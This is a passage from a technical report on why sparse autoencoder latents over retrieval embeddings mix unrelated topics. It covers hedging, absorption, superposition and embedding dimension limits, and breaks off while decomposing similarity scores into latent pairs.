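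With the same numbers, a mostly stylistic latent can look like a mixture of topics. At $r=0.6$ the average direction has a cosine of 0.90 with the style and only 0.25 with each of the three topics. A passage on blood pressure, rainfall or television gives an activation of 0.86, and a passage on cooking in the same style gives 0.70. If the latent's threshold lies between these two values, the latent fires only on the three unrelated topics, even though most of its direction is the style that the cooking passage shares.

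*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied this effect under that name. Its simplest experiment trained a sparse autoencoder with one latent on artificial vectors made of two features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the latent learned only the more common one. When the second feature occurred only with the first, in 20% of the cases where the first was present, the latent also learned the second, at about a quarter of the strength of the first. The calculation above, applied to this set-up without the bias terms, gives a ratio of 0.24.

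Raising the penalty on activations did not help in that case, because the latent was already active whenever the second feature appeared. When the two features were only correlated, only a strong penalty removed the mixing. Mixing from correlation alone also disappeared when there was a latent for each feature. In a further experiment, a single latent had to reconstruct texts made of one parent feature and up to three child features, and it absorbed part of all three children. This closely resembles the case of a style with three topics.

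They also looked for hedging in sparse autoencoders trained on two language models, where nobody knows the true features. If old latents contain parts of missing features, they should lose those parts once the features get their own latents. To test this, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. The movement was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was above zero even at 65,536. BatchTopK dictionaries seemed to hedge more than those trained with a penalty on activations. When one new latent came to represent stylesheet links in web pages, the old latent that moved most along its direction was the one for "rel", the HTML attribute mainly used to make such links.

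Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a condition that predicts when a feature missing from the dictionary ends up inside an existing latent. The feature can stay in the reconstruction error if it varies widely while the latent is off. If it occurs only when the latent is on, as "labrador" occurs only with "dog", an optimal dictionary has to add the feature's direction to the latent, however different the two directions are. A topic that nearly always comes in one style is therefore likely to end up in the latent for that style, and a topic that appears in many styles is less likely to. The proof covers dictionaries that penalise the size of activations. TopK and BatchTopK limit the number of active latents instead, so the result is only a guide for the retrieval dictionaries.

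Rare topics are the most at risk of sharing a latent. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries to get their own latent. The smallest of these is about 43 times the size of the SimLM dictionary, which has 24,576 latents. The comparison is loose, because a language model's activations at every token are probably far more varied than a retriever's passage embeddings, but the SimLM dictionary still seems small for the subjects of 8.8 million web passages.

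The results of O'Neill and colleagues appear to conflict with this. They trained separate dictionaries on embeddings of astronomy and machine learning abstracts, and their labels predicted activations better when the dictionary had fewer latents and a smaller $k$. They suggest that the latents became coarser and therefore easier to label. This is consistent with hedging, because how easy a merged latent is to label depends on which topics were merged. Two neighbouring topics within astronomy usually have a name that covers both, whereas the nearest topics in a general web collection may share only a style, in which case a label-writer looking for a common subject will not find one.

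A tester can recognise a shortage of latents when the clusters described in the previous section all activate the latent at similar strengths and no other latent in the dictionary is specific to any of them. The reconstruction error provides a further check that takes little compute. In the three-topic example, the average direction leaves 27% of the squared length unexplained, and the errors for the three topics point 120 degrees away from one another. With real embeddings, the tester can average the errors over each cluster's passages. If the averages stay large and point in different directions, the dictionary lacks latents for those topics. The same averages for a latent known to be clean serve as a baseline. The tester can also add latents and continue training, as Chanin and colleagues did, to see whether the topics separate, but this takes more compute.

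A dictionary with many latents can produce a different kind of mixture, through absorption. When narrow latents cover the common examples of a broad feature, the broad latent may stop firing on them. In Chanin and colleagues' illustration, a latent for US cities fails to fire on New York and Detroit, which have their own latents. Dorrell describes such a broad latent as one more narrow category, meaning "none of the others". A latent for science explainers could stop firing on heart disease and hurricanes but still fire on blood pressure, coastal rainfall and how television signals work, which look like an arbitrary selection. A tester can detect absorption by finding texts that fit the latent's broad label but don't activate it, then checking whether each skipped topic has its own active latent. Widening the dictionary makes absorption worse and narrowing it makes hedging worse, so neither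 is a safe fix.

### A shared property that the label-writer missed

A label-writer looking at texts on three topics may overlook what the texts have in common, because topics are easy to name. The texts could all be news reports, answers to "what is" questions, unusually long passages or pages with many figures. O'Neill and colleagues found latents for humorous writing and for critiques of scientific theories alongside the topical ones. Their label-writer saw both texts that activated the latent and texts that did not. This probably helps, because humour is easier to notice when compared with a non-humorous abstract on the same subject.

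The property can also be an abstract idea. One of Park and colleagues' queries is about when a pregnant woman's womb rises above the pelvis, and the correct passage compares the growing uterus to a balloon. The latents shared by the query and passage include "Growth and development in various contexts" and "Concept of elevation and progress". The words "in various contexts" suggest that the activating passages covered many subjects. But growing and rising are real parts of this match, so it would be wrong to call these latents mixed just because their activating passages cover different subjects.

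Properties of this kind are common, so the latents for them should fire often. Park and colleagues describe the high-frequency latents of the SimLM dictionary as abstract and less interpretable. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens are caused by the model's activations rather than by a failure of training, as Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the space spanned by these latents' directions from the activations and trained a new sparse autoencoder on what remained. The new dictionary had almost no frequently firing latents. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the frequent ones appeared again.

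Some of the frequent latents tracked simple properties that no list of topics would reveal, such as the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, the difference between content words and function words, or the first letter of the next word. A retriever has one embedding per passage and does not predict the next word, so its frequent latents must have other meanings, but the same method applies. Sun and colleagues computed rank correlations between each latent and measurable properties of the text, and counted a correlation above 0.4 in absolute value as a match. For a retriever, the properties could be the passage's length, its share of digits, whether it contains a question or list, and its source website.

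Other frequent latents responded to the main subject of the current text, whatever it was. One pair of latents seemed to separate casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations toward one latent or the other, and a language model then judged which of the two subjects the continuation resembled. For the 11 most successful pairs, the judge was undecided in 2–5% of cases when it compared the continuation with examples from the same text, and in 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. Such a latent would fail every test for a single meaning, although its use is consistent within each text. There is no evidence yet of such latents in retrieval embeddings.

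Sun and colleagues still leave more than half of the frequent latents unexplained, and they suspect that some of these are noisy collections of unrelated sparse features. A high firing rate is a reason to look for a shared property, but there may not be one.

A latent's opposite can also help identify what the latent represents. Sun and colleagues found that frequent latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, and most latents that fired on over 30% of tokens had such a partner. Dorrell's explanation is that activations cannot be negative, so a property that varies in both directions around a typical value takes two latents, one for each side. In his one-dimensional case, an optimal dictionary uses one latent for a property present less than half the time and two for a property present more often. If a puzzling latent fires on short factual answers and its opposite on long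 personal stories, comparing the two lists of passages will suggest a label that neither list would suggest alone.

Latent 8033 does not fit this account, because it fires on almost every passage. If training penalized activations, moving such a constant component into $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ would lower the loss. BatchTopK has no such penalty, which may be why a latent that is nearly always on can persist, even though it takes up one of the roughly 32 active latents per text.

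The most direct test is to vary the property and the topic separately. A language model can rewrite ten activating passages in another style without changing the facts, and rewrite ten passages on new subjects in the suspected style. If the property explains the latent, the activation should drop in the first set and appear in the second. If the activation follows the topics instead, the latent is mixed. A latent like the one in the calculation above, which is mostly style with a little of each topic, would drop only partly in the first set and activate more weakly in the second.

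### Several topics in one passage

A passage can itself mix unrelated topics. A local news roundup might mention a blood pressure clinic, heavy rain on the coast and the cast of a new series, and the retriever must pool these topics into one embedding. If it averages the token vectors, each topic contributes roughly in proportion to its number of tokens. If it uses a marker token, each topic's contribution depends on what the network learned to keep.

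Suppose the three topics' directions are at right angles and contribute equally to the roundup's embedding. Scaled to length 1, the embedding has a dot product of 0.58 with each direction. Reconstructing it takes three active latents, each at 0.58, if the dictionary has one latent per topic, but only one, at 1.0, if it has a latent for the combination. The combined latent thus leaves two more latents available under the limit $k$. If such roundups are common in the training texts, this lowers the error in reconstructing the rest of their content.

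Earlier work cited by Chanin and colleagues makes the same point about a "red triangle" latent that appears alongside latents for "red" and "triangle". Dorrell shows that, with enough latents, a penalty on activations can be lowest when each text has its own latent. Combined latents are therefore more likely in large dictionaries, whereas hedging is worst in small ones. If a larger dictionary splits the latent into its three topics, having too few latents probably caused the mixing. If the latent remains there alongside separate latents for each topic, it probably represents the combination.

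Reading the strongest passages one at a time is often enough to tell a combined latent from a hedged one. Each strong passage covers several topics if the latent is combined, but only one if it is hedged. For the combined latent, passages about blood pressure alone reach only about 58% of the top activation, if they exceed the threshold at all. To confirm the difference, the tester can split the strongest passages into sentences and encode each one separately. The sentences of a roundup should activate the latents for their own topics, and the combined latent only weakly.

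Pooling can also hide a topic. In Cai and colleagues' example about Marx's theory of profit, the passage uses the words "surplus value" and discusses how employers extract it. Their latent "Surplus value and capitalist profit" was inactive on the passage's own embedding and became active only on additional vectors that approximate embeddings of a summary, a statement of purpose or a set of questions and answers about the passage. They argue that meanings spread over a passage or left implicit are hard to recover from its embedding. When the main subject stays below the threshold, the remaining latents are more likely to be vague, and the explanation makes the match look worse than it is.

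### The dictionary's training texts and the limit on active latents

A dictionary has latents for what was common in its training texts. Cai and colleagues trained theirs on 84,860 documents from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, along with queries and generated texts. They then applied it to other kinds of text, including news articles, tweets and debates. A news report about an actor's illness may have no suitable latent in this dictionary, but its embedding still activates the latents that fit best, even if they fit poorly. Several topics that were rare in training can therefore activate the same latent because no closer one exists. Both Cai and colleagues and Park and colleagues list dependence on the training texts as a limitation.

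Dorrell gives an extreme example from GPT-2 small. One latent in a dictionary trained on web text fired on islands and beaches, but when he applied the dictionary to computer code, the same latent fired inside nested indentation. Someone labelling the latent from both collections would call it mixed, although it may have fired on only one topic in the web text. This could easily happen in a retriever if one team trains the dictionary on public data and another uses it to explain searches of legal or medical records.

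Dorrell's theory also provides a check that needs no labels. In an optimal dictionary, no latent should fire only when some other latent is active. Dorrell tested about 14 million pairs of latents on the web text and found no violations. English Wikipedia had none either, but French and German Wikipedia and several code collections did. The number of violations grew as the test texts became less like the training texts. For a retriever, one would count the violating pairs on the training collection and on the collection being searched. A simpler check is to see whether the latent was already mixed on the training texts.

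Fixing the number of active latents can add unrelated topics to a latent's weak activations. Cai and colleagues use a TopK dictionary with $k=256$, so a one-line tweet can activate as many latents as a long article. Once the first few dozen latents have reconstructed most of a short text's embedding, the rest fit the small remaining error and may have little to do with the text's subject. Strengthening or weakening the key latents had the expected effect on search results in six of seven collections, but not in Signal-1M, which consists of tweets. Cai and colleagues suggest that the tweets are too short and varied to share a set of key latents. The mismatch between the tweets and StackExchange or the large $k$ could also have contributed, and their experiment does not separate these explanations.

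Park and colleagues' dictionaries did worse on the intrusion test at larger $k$, with the success rate falling from 86% at $k=32$ to 76% at $k=128$. The test uses each latent's nine strongest passages, so extra weak activations cannot explain much of the drop, and the latents themselves must have become less coherent. The fixed threshold in Park and colleagues' BatchTopK dictionaries should reduce needless activations, because a short text may exceed it on only a few latents. Some will remain, since an activation just above the threshold still counts as active.

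Such activations are small and have little effect on the reconstructed embedding, since an activation of 0.5 contributes a hundredth of the squared length that an activation of 5 does. If rainfall and television passages activate a blood pressure latent only at this level, and removing the latent hardly changes their reconstruction error, the extra topics are an artefact of the limit $k$. Interference from overlapping features may look the same. Retraining with a smaller $k$ helps to tell the two apart, because needless activations should mostly disappear, while interference strong enough to matter should remain.

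A latent can mix topics for several reasons at once, as when a style raises $r$ and the dictionary also has too few latents. The easiest tests are to reread the passages that activate the latent most strongly, one at a time, and to run the latent on the dictionary's training texts. These tests may make retraining unnecessary.

| Cause | Sign | Distinguishing test |
|---|---|---|
| Interference between overlapping features | One clear topic at the top of the range and a miscellany at the bottom | The weak topics remain after retraining with a smaller $k$ |
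| Too few latents | Several topics at similar strengths, none with its own latent | Added latents take over the topics, and the old direction shifts |
| Absorption by narrower latents | A broad subject with unexplained gaps | The skipped topics activate latents of their own |
| Missed shared property | Unrelated topics in the same style, format or length, often with a high firing rate | The activation follows the property when a rewrite changes the style and keeps the facts |
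| Several topics in one passage | Each of the strongest passages covers several topics | Separate sentences activate different latents |
| Mismatch with the training texts | Extra topics appear only in the new collection | The latent has one meaning on its training texts |
| Limit $k$ too high for short texts | Extra topics appear at barely active levels, mostly in short texts | Removing the latent hardly changes the error, and a smaller $k$ removes the extra topics |

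## Whether retrieval embeddings hold more features than dimensions

Interference can mix unrelated topics in a latent only if the retriever represents those topics with overlapping directions. If an embedding holds several thousand features in 768 dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, whatever dictionary one trains. If it holds a few hundred, the directions could all be orthogonal, and the mixing would probably have another cause. Some evidence supports the larger number, but most of it would look much the same if the number were small.

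Whether an embedding holds a feature depends on the decoder used to read it. Shi and colleagues define superposition as the case where the features' directions overlap and a single decoder recovers the value of every feature to a stated accuracy. They count the recoverable features per dimension, and a count above 1 means the embedding holds more features than dimensions. This count can change a great deal with the type of decoder.

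If 10,000 independent and equally common features have random directions in 768 dimensions, and each text has 32 of them at strength 1, a linear decoder can recover at most 7.7% of the features' variance on average, because 768 is 7.7% of 10,000. A decoder with a threshold can recover 84%. The dot product of the embedding with a feature's direction is about 1 if the text has the feature and about 0 if it doesn't, give or take 0.2. If the decoder reports every feature whose dot product is above 0.7, it finds about 30 of the 32 and adds about 3 false ones. A sparse autoencoder's encoder has such a threshold but the similarity score doesn't, so latents can separate features that the score partly mixes together.

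### Word vectors as sums of senses

The idea that one vector can store several meanings as a sum is older than its use on retrievers. Arora and colleagues (2018), whose result Shi and colleagues summarise, studied word embeddings in which each word has one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in. They proved, under a model of how text is generated, that the vector of an ambiguous word is approximately a sum of vectors for its senses, with more frequent senses weighted more heavily. For "season" this would give

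$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{season}} \approx \alpha_1\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{time of year}} + \alpha_2\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{television series}}$$

Any vector can be written as the sum of two others in infinitely many ways, so the parts of this sum can't be found one word at a time. Sparse coding, the method they used, works on the whole vocabulary at once. It looks for a set of directions such that each word's vector can be rebuilt from only a few of them. The television direction would also help rebuild "episode" and "sitcom", and the time-of-year direction would help with "autumn" and "harvest". A sparse autoencoder applies the same principle, but uses a trained encoder instead of a separate search for each vector.

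This result supports the assumption behind latents, that meanings add up as directions and a sparse method can separate them. It does not show that the directions overlap, because the two senses of "season" could be at right angles and their sum would look no different. A language has more word senses than a word vector has dimensions, but many senses could be combinations of a smaller number of broad directions, such as weather, time and entertainment.

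A retriever also has less need to add a word's senses together. A fixed word vector has to cover every use of the word, because it is the same in every context. A retriever's encoder uses the context, so the embedding of a passage on the second season of a sitcom need not encode anything about the time of year. The closest match to Arora and colleagues' setting would be a one-word query such as "season", which gives the encoder no context to determine the sense.

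### Unreadable dimensions and the effect of rotation

SimLM's raw dimensions scored 46% on the intrusion test and its sparse autoencoder latents scored 86%, but this gap could arise without superposition. Rotating all the embeddings together changes no similarity score, so training does not favor readable dimensions, however few features there are. Park and colleagues expected the dimensions to be polysemantic and took the gap as support for using a sparse autoencoder.

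An embedding with two dimensions could represent two topics, blood pressure at $(1,\,0)$ and rainfall at $(0,\,1)$. Rotating the space by 45 degrees moves blood pressure to $(0.71,\,0.71)$ and rainfall to $(-0.71,\,0.71)$. The second dimension now responds equally to both topics, so a reader who looked at the passages that score highest on it would call it mixed, even though two dimensions are enough for each topic to have its own.

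If SimLM's 768-dimensional embeddings held exactly 768 features at right angles, a random rotation would put a little of every feature into every dimension. Unreadable dimensions are therefore to be expected whether the embeddings hold 100 features, 768 or 10,000.

The rotation argument does not explain why the dimensions scored well above chance. The training algorithm and the network's normalisation layers treat dimensions separately, which may align some features with them. Alternatively, any direction might score about as well. Shi and colleagues report that Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found coherent patterns among the top examples of random directions about as often as among those of trained neurons. The nine passages out of 8.8 million that lie furthest along any direction probably have something in common. Running the intrusion test on random directions in SimLM's space would show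 whether its dimensions score higher than random directions.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because the latents can point in any direction and there are 32 times as many of them as dimensions. Independent component analysis could separate these effects, since its directions can also point anywhere but there are at most 768 of them, one per dimension. If those 768 directions scored about 0.86, better axes would explain the whole gap. If they scored 0.60, the additional directions would matter, although some of the benefit could come from dividing broad topics into narrower ones.

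The argument also applies to the earlier paper *Interpreting Dense Retrieval as Mixture of Topics* (Zhan and colleagues, 2021), which divided the vector into chunks along its existing dimensions and interpreted each chunk without a dictionary. Park and colleagues object that a rotation would move content between the chunks. If a chunk has a topic, something other than the similarity score must have caused this.

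### Dictionaries with more latents than dimensions

If unreadable dimensions can't settle the question, one could try counting the readable latents, and the dictionaries of O'Neill and colleagues are a good case for this. They embedded 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine learning abstracts with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which produces embeddings of 1,536 dimensions. Their three main dictionary sizes have 3,072 latents ($k=16$), 6,144 latents ($k=32$) and 9,216 latents ($k=64$), and every latent fired on at least one abstract.

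GPT-4o-mini was given each latent's label and six new abstracts, three that activated the latent and three that did not. For each abstract, it output a confidence from −1 to 1 that the latent would fire. The label's score is the correlation between these confidences and whether the latent fired. The median score was between 0.65 and 0.71 for machine learning and between 0.85 and 0.98 for astronomy. Scores fell as the dictionaries grew, so the median of 0.85 is presumably for the dictionary with 9,216 latents. If so, half of its latents, about 4,600, have labels that predict their activity at least that well, which is three times the number of embedding dimensions.

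Those latents may not stand for 4,600 separate features, which would weaken this evidence for superposition. The researchers chose the number of latents before training, and an auxiliary loss pushes idle latents into use. The labels also only had to distinguish three activating abstracts from three others in the same field. Two latents that respond to slightly different sets of papers on dark matter could both have the label "dark matter" and score well.

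O'Neill and colleagues found structure among the latents that adds to this doubt. In larger dictionaries they saw feature splitting, where several latents divide up the direction of one latent in a smaller dictionary. Within a single dictionary they found feature families, each with a "parent" latent that fires often and several "child" latents that fire less often. They suggest that the parent represents a broad concept that its children share. A family on galaxies might have children for spiral, dwarf and merging galaxies. If the embedding placed galaxies on a plane by size and shape, ten latents could each cover one region of that plane and have an accurate label, even though the plane has only two dimensions.

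Something like this does occur in language models. Shi and colleagues describe work by Engels and colleagues, who found that the days of the week and the months are each arranged in a circle in a two-dimensional subspace. One could call the months twelve features in two dimensions, or a single circular feature that needs two dimensions. The choice affects the count but has little effect on explanations of ranking. A latent for January that overlaps with its neighbours on the circle will respond weakly to February, but a reader would hardly call that latent mixed. Superposition can explain a latent that fires on both blood pressure and rainfall only if it makes unrelated topics overlap, and a large number of labelled latents is not evidence that it does.

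The reconstruction error gives another hint about the number of features. O'Neill and colleagues varied the number of latents from two to nine times the number of dimensions and found that, for a fixed $k$, the error is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, where $n$ is the number of latents and $\alpha$ is between 0.12 and 0.18. Doubling the number of latents therefore reduces the error by 8–12%. If the embeddings held a definite number of features, one would expect the error to level off soon after the number of latents reached it. The power law instead holds up to 13,824 latents, which suggests either that there are more features than that or that topics blend into one another and have no definite number.

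### Gaussian vectors and random networks

An alternative is to test how well a sparse autoencoder does on vectors that contain no features. Heap and colleagues compared 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, which are pre-trained word vectors, with a control set of random vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance. They trained sparse autoencoders on both sets with a range of penalties on activation, then compared how much variance the autoencoders explained at different levels of sparsity. If word vectors are sums of a few features, a sparse autoencoder should be able to explain the same share of variance with sparser activations on the GloVe vectors than on the Gaussian ones.

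GloVe vectors did better than their control, but by a smaller margin than artificial data did. In the artificial data, Heap and colleagues knew the features, each vector combined only a few of them, and a sparse autoencoder with enough latents and the right penalty recovered them almost perfectly. The smaller margin for GloVe means real word vectors have less of this structure, or have it in a form that a sparse autoencoder captures less well. Heap and colleagues used a single random seed.

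Heap and colleagues then passed the word vectors and the Gaussian vectors through a two-layer network with random weights and trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs. The trade-off between variance and sparsity improved for both sets. In the artificial data, the outputs from the real features were only slightly easier to reconstruct than those from Gaussian noise, although the inputs had differed greatly. An untrained network can therefore make noise look as if it contains sparse features. In a two-dimensional example, the points form arms along a few directions, and the random network leaves fewer points in the gaps between the arms.

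Gaussian vectors are too weak a control for a retriever's embeddings, which come from a much deeper network. SimLM's dictionary reconstructs embeddings fairly well from about 32 latents, but this could partly be due to the architecture and the words in the passages. In Heap and colleagues' main experiments on language models, the reconstruction measures for trained and randomised models were also closer to each other than to those for a control given fresh noise at every token. The natural baseline for SimLM is the same network with random weights, run on the same passages.

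Even a large gap over the proper baseline would show at most that the embeddings are sparse, not that they hold more features than dimensions. If GloVe had 200 sparse features at right angles in its 300 dimensions, a sparse autoencoder would still do better on it than on Gaussian vectors. The gap could also reflect ordinary correlations between dimensions. If the Gaussian vectors matched the variance of the word vectors but not these correlations, the correlations alone would make the word vectors easier to compress.

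### The limit on which documents a query can return

A different result about dimensions is easy to confuse with superposition. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked which sets of documents a retriever can return at all. In two dimensions, four documents can sit at the north, east, south and west points of a circle. A query pointing north-east returns the north and east documents as its top two, and three other queries return the other neighbouring pairs. No query returns north and south together, or east and west, because moving towards one moves away from the other. Only four of the six possible pairs can be returned, wherever the documents sit on the circle.

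The theorem extends this to any number of dimensions. Suppose there are $n$ documents and that for every set of $r$ documents some query scores all of them higher than the rest, by a margin of at least $2\gamma$. If all embeddings have length 1 and $d$ dimensions, then

$$\binom{n}{r} \le \left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}$$

The left side is the number of possible sets. The proof compares the queries for two different sets. Each set contains a document that the other lacks, and the two queries must rank these documents in opposite orders by a clear margin. The queries are therefore at least $2\gamma$ apart, and only a limited number of points on a sphere can all be that far from one another.

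With a margin of 0.2 ($\gamma=0.1$), embeddings need at least 6 dimensions to return every pair from 1,000 documents, which is a very weak requirement. But the minimum grows roughly in proportion to the set size $r$. For MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages, the formula gives a minimum of about 60 dimensions for every set of 10, 516 for every set of 100 and 4,200 for every set of 1,000. SimLM's 768 dimensions are therefore too few to return every set of 1,000 passages with that margin.

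The true requirement is higher than this bound. Weller and colleagues adjusted the document and query vectors directly, without any text, until every pair of documents was the top two for some query. For 100 documents this took more than 18 dimensions, while the bound is 4. They then fitted a cubic curve to results at small sizes and extrapolated it to larger ones. The curve gives a limit of 1.7 million documents for 768 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. These are long extrapolations, but they suggest that SimLM can't return every pair of MS MARCO passages either.

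They also built a test collection called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing the things a person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "Who likes X?", each with two correct documents. Embedding models with 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents in the top 100, while keyword search was nearly perfect. Training a model on similar examples with other items barely helped, so the unfamiliar style of the texts was not the main problem. On a smaller version with only the 46 documents that are correct for some query, the best embedding model placed fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its top two. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once, answered every query correctly.

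The theorem counts sets of documents and holds whether the features are at right angles, overlap or don't exist, so it can't be evidence for superposition. Superposition alone would also do much less damage than the LIMIT results show, even though the collection draws on 1,850 items and a 1,024-dimensional model has fewer dimensions than that. Suppose every item had a random direction in 1,024 dimensions, each document's embedding were the sum of 50 item directions, and the query were the direction of one item. Correct documents would score about 1 and the others about 0, each give or take 0.22, and about 95% of the correct documents would reach the top 100. Real models do far worse, so either they don't store the items in such an orderly way or their queries don't pick out the right one. Weller and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the small version of LIMIT, because 12 dimensions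 were enough when they adjusted the vectors directly.

### Toy models and trained networks

The firmest results on superposition, such as the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, come from toy models, where the researcher chooses the features and can inspect their directions. Shi and colleagues also review a model by Scherlis and colleagues (2022) that gives a more exact condition. In this model, sharing dimensions helps only when the features' values have heavier tails than a Gaussian distribution, and then only for features of middling importance. The model gives more important features their own dimensions and drops the least important. For a property that a text either has or lacks, the condition on the tails holds when fewer than about 21% of texts have the property, which is true of nearly every topic in a web collection.

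This makes superposition plausible in a retriever, but the toy models had to reconstruct their features, while a retriever only has to rank documents. Toy models have also mixed features when they had enough dimensions for all of them. According to the survey, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found neurons in such networks that responded to several features, because the random starting weights had placed those features on the same neuron and training left them there.

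The features of a trained network are unknown, so researchers rely on indirect measurements. Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted that superposition would make a language model's loss fall in inverse proportion to its width (an exponent of 1), and measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. For this comparison, they treated each token as one feature and examined only the model's output layer. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found that the summed activations of three neurons almost perfectly separated a compound word from other combinations of its tokens, although each neuron also responded to unrelated phrases. They interpreted this as superposition but did not try to show that the network had more features than neurons.

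Substitute measures can also give conflicting results. Two groups used sparse autoencoders to estimate how the number of features changes when a network becomes more resistant to adversarial inputs (inputs designed to fool it). Gorton and Lewis (2025) found lower reconstruction error in more resistant image classifiers and interpreted this as less superposition. Bereska and colleagues (2025) estimated the effective number of features from the spread of activation over latents and found that it could rise with resistance. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much of the mixing in a trained network comes from a shortage of dimensions and how much from rotation or chance effects of training.

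### What a decisive test would need

A researcher testing a retriever would have to start from properties they know and control, because they can't confirm the number of features from a dictionary alone. For SimLM, which has 768 dimensions, the test would need more than 768 properties that vary independently. Properties in ordinary text don't, so a detector for umbrellas would score well by recognising rain, even if the embedding had no direction for umbrellas.

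Generated passages solve this problem, and LIMIT's list of 1,850 items is a convenient source for them. One could generate 100,000 short passages that each mention ten random items, encode them with SimLM, and train a detector for each item on half of the passages. Each detector should consist of one direction and one threshold, like a latent. Dividing the number of items that the detectors recover accurately on the other half by 768 gives the number of recoverable features per dimension. If 1,500 items were recovered, SimLM's embeddings would hold more features than dimensions in Shi and colleagues' sense, at least for texts of this kind. If only 300 were recovered, the result would be harder to interpret, because SimLM was not trained on lists of random items and its training may never have required it to distinguish them.

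The same passages should also go through a copy of SimLM with random weights. If that copy scored equally well, the capacity would come from the words and the architecture, and the score would be little evidence of what the retriever learned. Replacing each item in the test passages with a synonym, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", would check whether the detectors respond to a meaning or only to a word.

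Varying the width would test whether a shortage of dimensions causes the overlap. One could train the same retriever on the same data with 128, 256, 768 and 1,536 dimensions and measure the cosines between the detectors' directions for unrelated items. If the overlap comes from crowding, it should shrink steadily as dimensions are added. Stevinson and colleagues (2026) saw this in small classifiers, whose directions became orthogonal once there were as many dimensions as classes. Overlap that stayed the same at every width would point to the training data or process. One could then add a sentence about rainfall to passages on unrelated subjects and check whether their scores for blood pressure queries rise more than they do after adding a sentence on some other topic. If they do, and only when the rainfall and blood pressure directions overlap, the interference affects the ranking as well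 as the latents.

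## Explaining a ranking with latents and where mixed ones mislead

A list of shared latents accounts for only part of a similarity score, because the retriever compares whole embeddings. If one of the latents is mixed or vague, even that part is easy to misread.

### From a dot product to pairs of latents

Let $u_i$ be the activation of latent $i$ on the query and $v_j$ the activation of latent $j$ on the document. Each embedding equals its rebuilt version plus a reconstruction error:

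$$\mathbf{q} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i u_i\mathbf{w}_i + \mathbf{e}_q, \qquad \mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j v_j\mathbf{w}_j + \mathbf{e}_x$$

Multiplying the two gives the dot-product score:

$$\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \sum_i\sum_j u_i v_j\,(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j) \;+\; \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}\cdot\Big(\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i u_i\mathbf{w}_i + \sum_j v_j\mathbf{w}_j\Big) \;+\; \varepsilon$$

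Here $\varepsilon$ is the sum of all products that involve $\mathbf{e}_q$ or $\mathbf{e}_x$. A cosine score divides every term by the product of the two embeddings' lengths.

The double sum has one term for each pair of a query latent and a document latent, or 1,024 terms if 32 latents are active on each side. When a shared latent is paired with itself, the term is $u_i v_i$, because its decoder direction has length 1. At most 32 terms are of this kind, and usually far fewer. If the query and document share five latents, the other 1,019 terms each pair two different latents, such as "influenza" in the query and "vaccination" in the document. These cross terms contribute to the score whenever the two decoder directions are not at right angles.

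Most of the terms with $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ don't affect the ranking, because they are the same for every document. The exception is $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}\cdot\sum_j v_j\mathbf{w}_j$, which raises or lowers a document's score by an amount that depends on the document but not on the query.

Slight overlaps with the same sign across many pairs of latents matter more than a few large overlaps with random signs. If all activations are 1 and the decoder directions are random in 768 dimensions, the 1,019 cross terms mostly cancel out, typically adding up to about 1.2 in either direction, while the five shared latents contribute 5. But if the average dot product between the active latents is only 0.02, the cross terms add up to about 20.

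The directions in real dictionaries overlap. O'Neill and colleagues compared the direction each latent responds to with the direction it adds to the rebuilt embedding. The two should coincide if all latents are at right angles, but their cosine averaged only 0.57, and it tended to be lower for latents whose direction was close to another latent's. Zhang and Wang found that, in language models, latents with closer decoder directions also tend to have more similar labels (a rank correlation of 0.42). A cross term is therefore often a match between related subjects, which a reader would want to know about.

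*Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures the overlap as the average absolute cosine over all pairs of latents, where 0 means all directions are at right angles. This average is not very informative about a particular score, because the SimLM dictionary has about 302 million pairs and a few thousand very close ones would barely change it, even if those were the pairs that tend to be active together.

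Results from Kang and colleagues show how much the cross terms matter for ranking. They ranked MS MARCO passages once by the products of shared latents alone and once by the rebuilt embeddings, which also include the cross terms and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$. The mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct passage, was 0.272 for the shared latents and 0.298 for the rebuilt embeddings at $k=32$, and 0.331 and 0.346 at $k=128$. On a set of other search tasks, the gap at $k=128$ was larger, with 0.298 for the shared latents and 0.341 for the rebuilt embeddings.

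The shared latents thus contain most of the information needed for ranking, at least in a dictionary trained to preserve relative scores. Without that training term, the shared latents at $k=128$ reached only 0.276 on MS MARCO. The SimLM dictionary was trained on reconstruction alone, so its shared latents may explain the ranking less completely. An average over thousands of queries also doesn't show how much of any one score the shared latents explain.

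Nobody can read 1,024 terms, but there is a shorter form that needs no approximation. It splits only the document into latents and keeps the query whole:

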